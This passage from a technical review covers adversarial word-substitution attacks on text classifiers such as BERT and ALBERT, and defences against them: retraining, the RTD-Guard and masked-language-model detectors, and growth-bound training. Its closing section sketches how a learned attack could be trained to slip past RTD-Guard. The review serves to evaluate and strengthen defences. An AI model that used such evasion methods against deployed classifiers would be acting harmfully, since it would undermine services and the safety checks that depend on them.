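This requires attacks to make up more than 36% of inputs, and few services would ever receive that many. The threshold is about 10% on AG's News and 3% on Yelp.

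It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real robustness, because Fang and colleagues do not state whether they trained a new word finder against the retrained classifier. If they reused the old one, which was trained against the original classifier, an attacker who trained a new one might recover some of the lost success.

Zang and colleagues retrained an ALBERT classifier of film reviews on attacked texts from either their own learned soft-label attack or the particle swarm attack with the same dictionary of substitutes. They added different amounts of these texts to the training data, then ran both attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries per text. Texts from the learned attack protected ALBERT better than texts from the particle swarm attack, even against the particle swarm attack itself. The learned attack was also harder to defend against, whichever texts ALBERT was retrained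 on.

Zang and colleagues' attack starts over for each text, so it adapts to a retrained classifier. Their comparison is therefore a stronger test than one with a fixed policy, although it covers only one dataset and one victim model.

### Detecting attacked texts

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to recognise attacked texts as they arrive. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, do this with ELECTRA, a language model whose pre-training resembles the task. During that training, a small network replaces some words of a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to identify which words are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the finished model without further training:

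1. ELECTRA gives each word or piece of a word a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five items with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the victim with the text as received, $x$, and with the masked text, $x^m$.
4. If $c$ is the victim's label for $x$, it computes the squared change in that label's probability and reports an attack if this exceeds 0.09:

$$\big(P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x^m)\big)^2 > 0.09$$

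RTD-Guard's threshold corresponds to a change of 0.30 in probability. In one example, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and the victim classifier labelled a technology story as world news with a probability of 0.54. After masking, the classifier gave technology a probability of 0.96, which left at most 0.04 for world news. The probability of world news had fallen by at least 0.50, so RTD-Guard detected the attack.

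Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on AG's News, IMDB and Yelp with four attacks: TextFooler, a stricter version of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. When set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard detected between 96.3% and 100% of attacked texts. It had the best scores of the seven detectors in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Checking 2,444 news texts took 35 seconds, against 9 seconds for the classifier alone.

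A false-alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacks, a detector that catches 98% of attacks would flag 98 attacked texts and 990 ordinary ones, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, look instead at what happens when a language model rewrites parts of the text. Their detector masks one word at a time and lets RoBERTa fill the gap with its three likeliest words. It then queries the victim with each new version. The basic score is the share of these versions that get a different label from the text as received:

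$$S(x) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[F(u_{ij}) \neq F(x)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $k = 3$, and $u_{ij}$ is the text with the $j$-th replacement for word $i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. An ordinary text usually keeps its label after a replacement, but an attacked text often returns to its original label when RoBERTa replaces one of the attacker's words.

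For a 44-word news text, this takes 132 queries, plus one for the text itself. A faster version masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients, which reduces the 132 to 42. The faster version requires access to the victim model's parameters, so the model's owner can use it but an outside customer can't.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector with PWWS, TextFooler and two attacks that can misspell words, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. When the attacks targeted BERT, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was between 0.94 and 0.98 on AG's News and IMDB. The detector did worse on short texts, correctly classifying 86.8% of ordinary and TextFooler texts from SST-2, a dataset of single-sentence reviews.

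### Limiting the effect of a substitution

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train classifiers to react less to small changes in word vectors. Let $\mathcal{F}_i$ be one output of a network layer and $x_j$ one number in its input. A growth bound matrix $\mathcal{M}$ contains an upper limit on how strongly each input number can affect each output, for all permitted inputs:

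$$\left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{F}_i}{\partial x_j}(x) \right| \leq \mathcal{M}_{ij}$$

If an attack changes the input by $\delta$, the output can then change by no more than

$$|\mathcal{F}_i(x + \delta) - \mathcal{F}_i(x)| \leq \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\, |\delta_j|$$

For instance, if the limits for two inputs are 0.2 and 0.4 and the attack changes them by 0.5 and 0.25, the output changes by at most 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Training makes such limits smaller by adding all the entries of the matrix to the ordinary classification loss $L_{ce}$:

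$$L = (1 - \beta)\, L_{ce} + \beta \sum_{i,j} \mathcal{M}_{ij}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and low sensitivity. For a recurrent classifier of IMDB reviews, this training cut the sum of the entries from 96.5 to 45.3. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 76.8% under the PWWS attack and from 89.1% to 89.6% on ordinary reviews. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 90.6% in a test on 500 reviews, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. The best of 11 earlier defences in that comparison reached 84.4%.

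Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% on IMDB both as accuracy under the particle swarm attack and as certified robust accuracy, which is the share of texts on which no permitted substitution can change a correct label. Accuracy under one attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, and the same recurrent classifier was only 76.8% accurate under PWWS, which uses different substitutes.

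The guarantee is also weaker for BERT than the results suggest. Bouri and Saoud derive growth bound matrices for recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks, and in their BERT experiments they place a recurrent or convolutional network on top of BERT. The matrix therefore limits how much a change in BERT's vectors can change that network's output, but not how much a word substitution can change the vectors.

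### Has any defence faced an attack that adapts to it?

None of these three defences was tested against a reinforcement-learning attack, adaptive or not. RL-ATTACK appeared in November 2026, too late for all of them, but SDM-Attack, ReinforceBug and the attack by Zang and colleagues were already available.

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on a benchmark of texts that earlier attacks had produced against an undefended BERT. Those attacks did not have to avoid words that ELECTRA flags as suspicious. A learned attack could be trained to evade the detector by giving it the final reward only when the label changes and the detector does not flag the text. ELECTRA is public, so the attacker could run it locally and mask the same words as RTD-Guard. Testing each candidate would then take two queries to the victim instead of one, or 100 queries per step for an attack with 50 candidates. Successes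 would also be rarer because of the extra condition, so training might become much slower.

Zhang and colleagues discuss attacks that adapt to their detector but do not run one. They argue that such an attack would need texts that keep their wrong label after RoBERTa fills the gaps, and that this conflicts with the patterns of normal language RoBERTa has learned. The argument is weaker for attacks that take their substitutes from a masked language model, because a similar model would also tend to rate these words as likely. It is somewhat reassuring that RTD-Guard caught at least 98% of the texts from BAE, which chooses words this way, but BAE was not designed to avoid detection.

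Growth bound training could be vulnerable for a different reason. It makes the classifier less sensitive, so TextFooler and PWWS have smaller changes in its probabilities to follow. They may fail to find a harmful combination of words even if one exists. Training a policy on the defended classifier, with a reward for the whole attack path, would test this directly.
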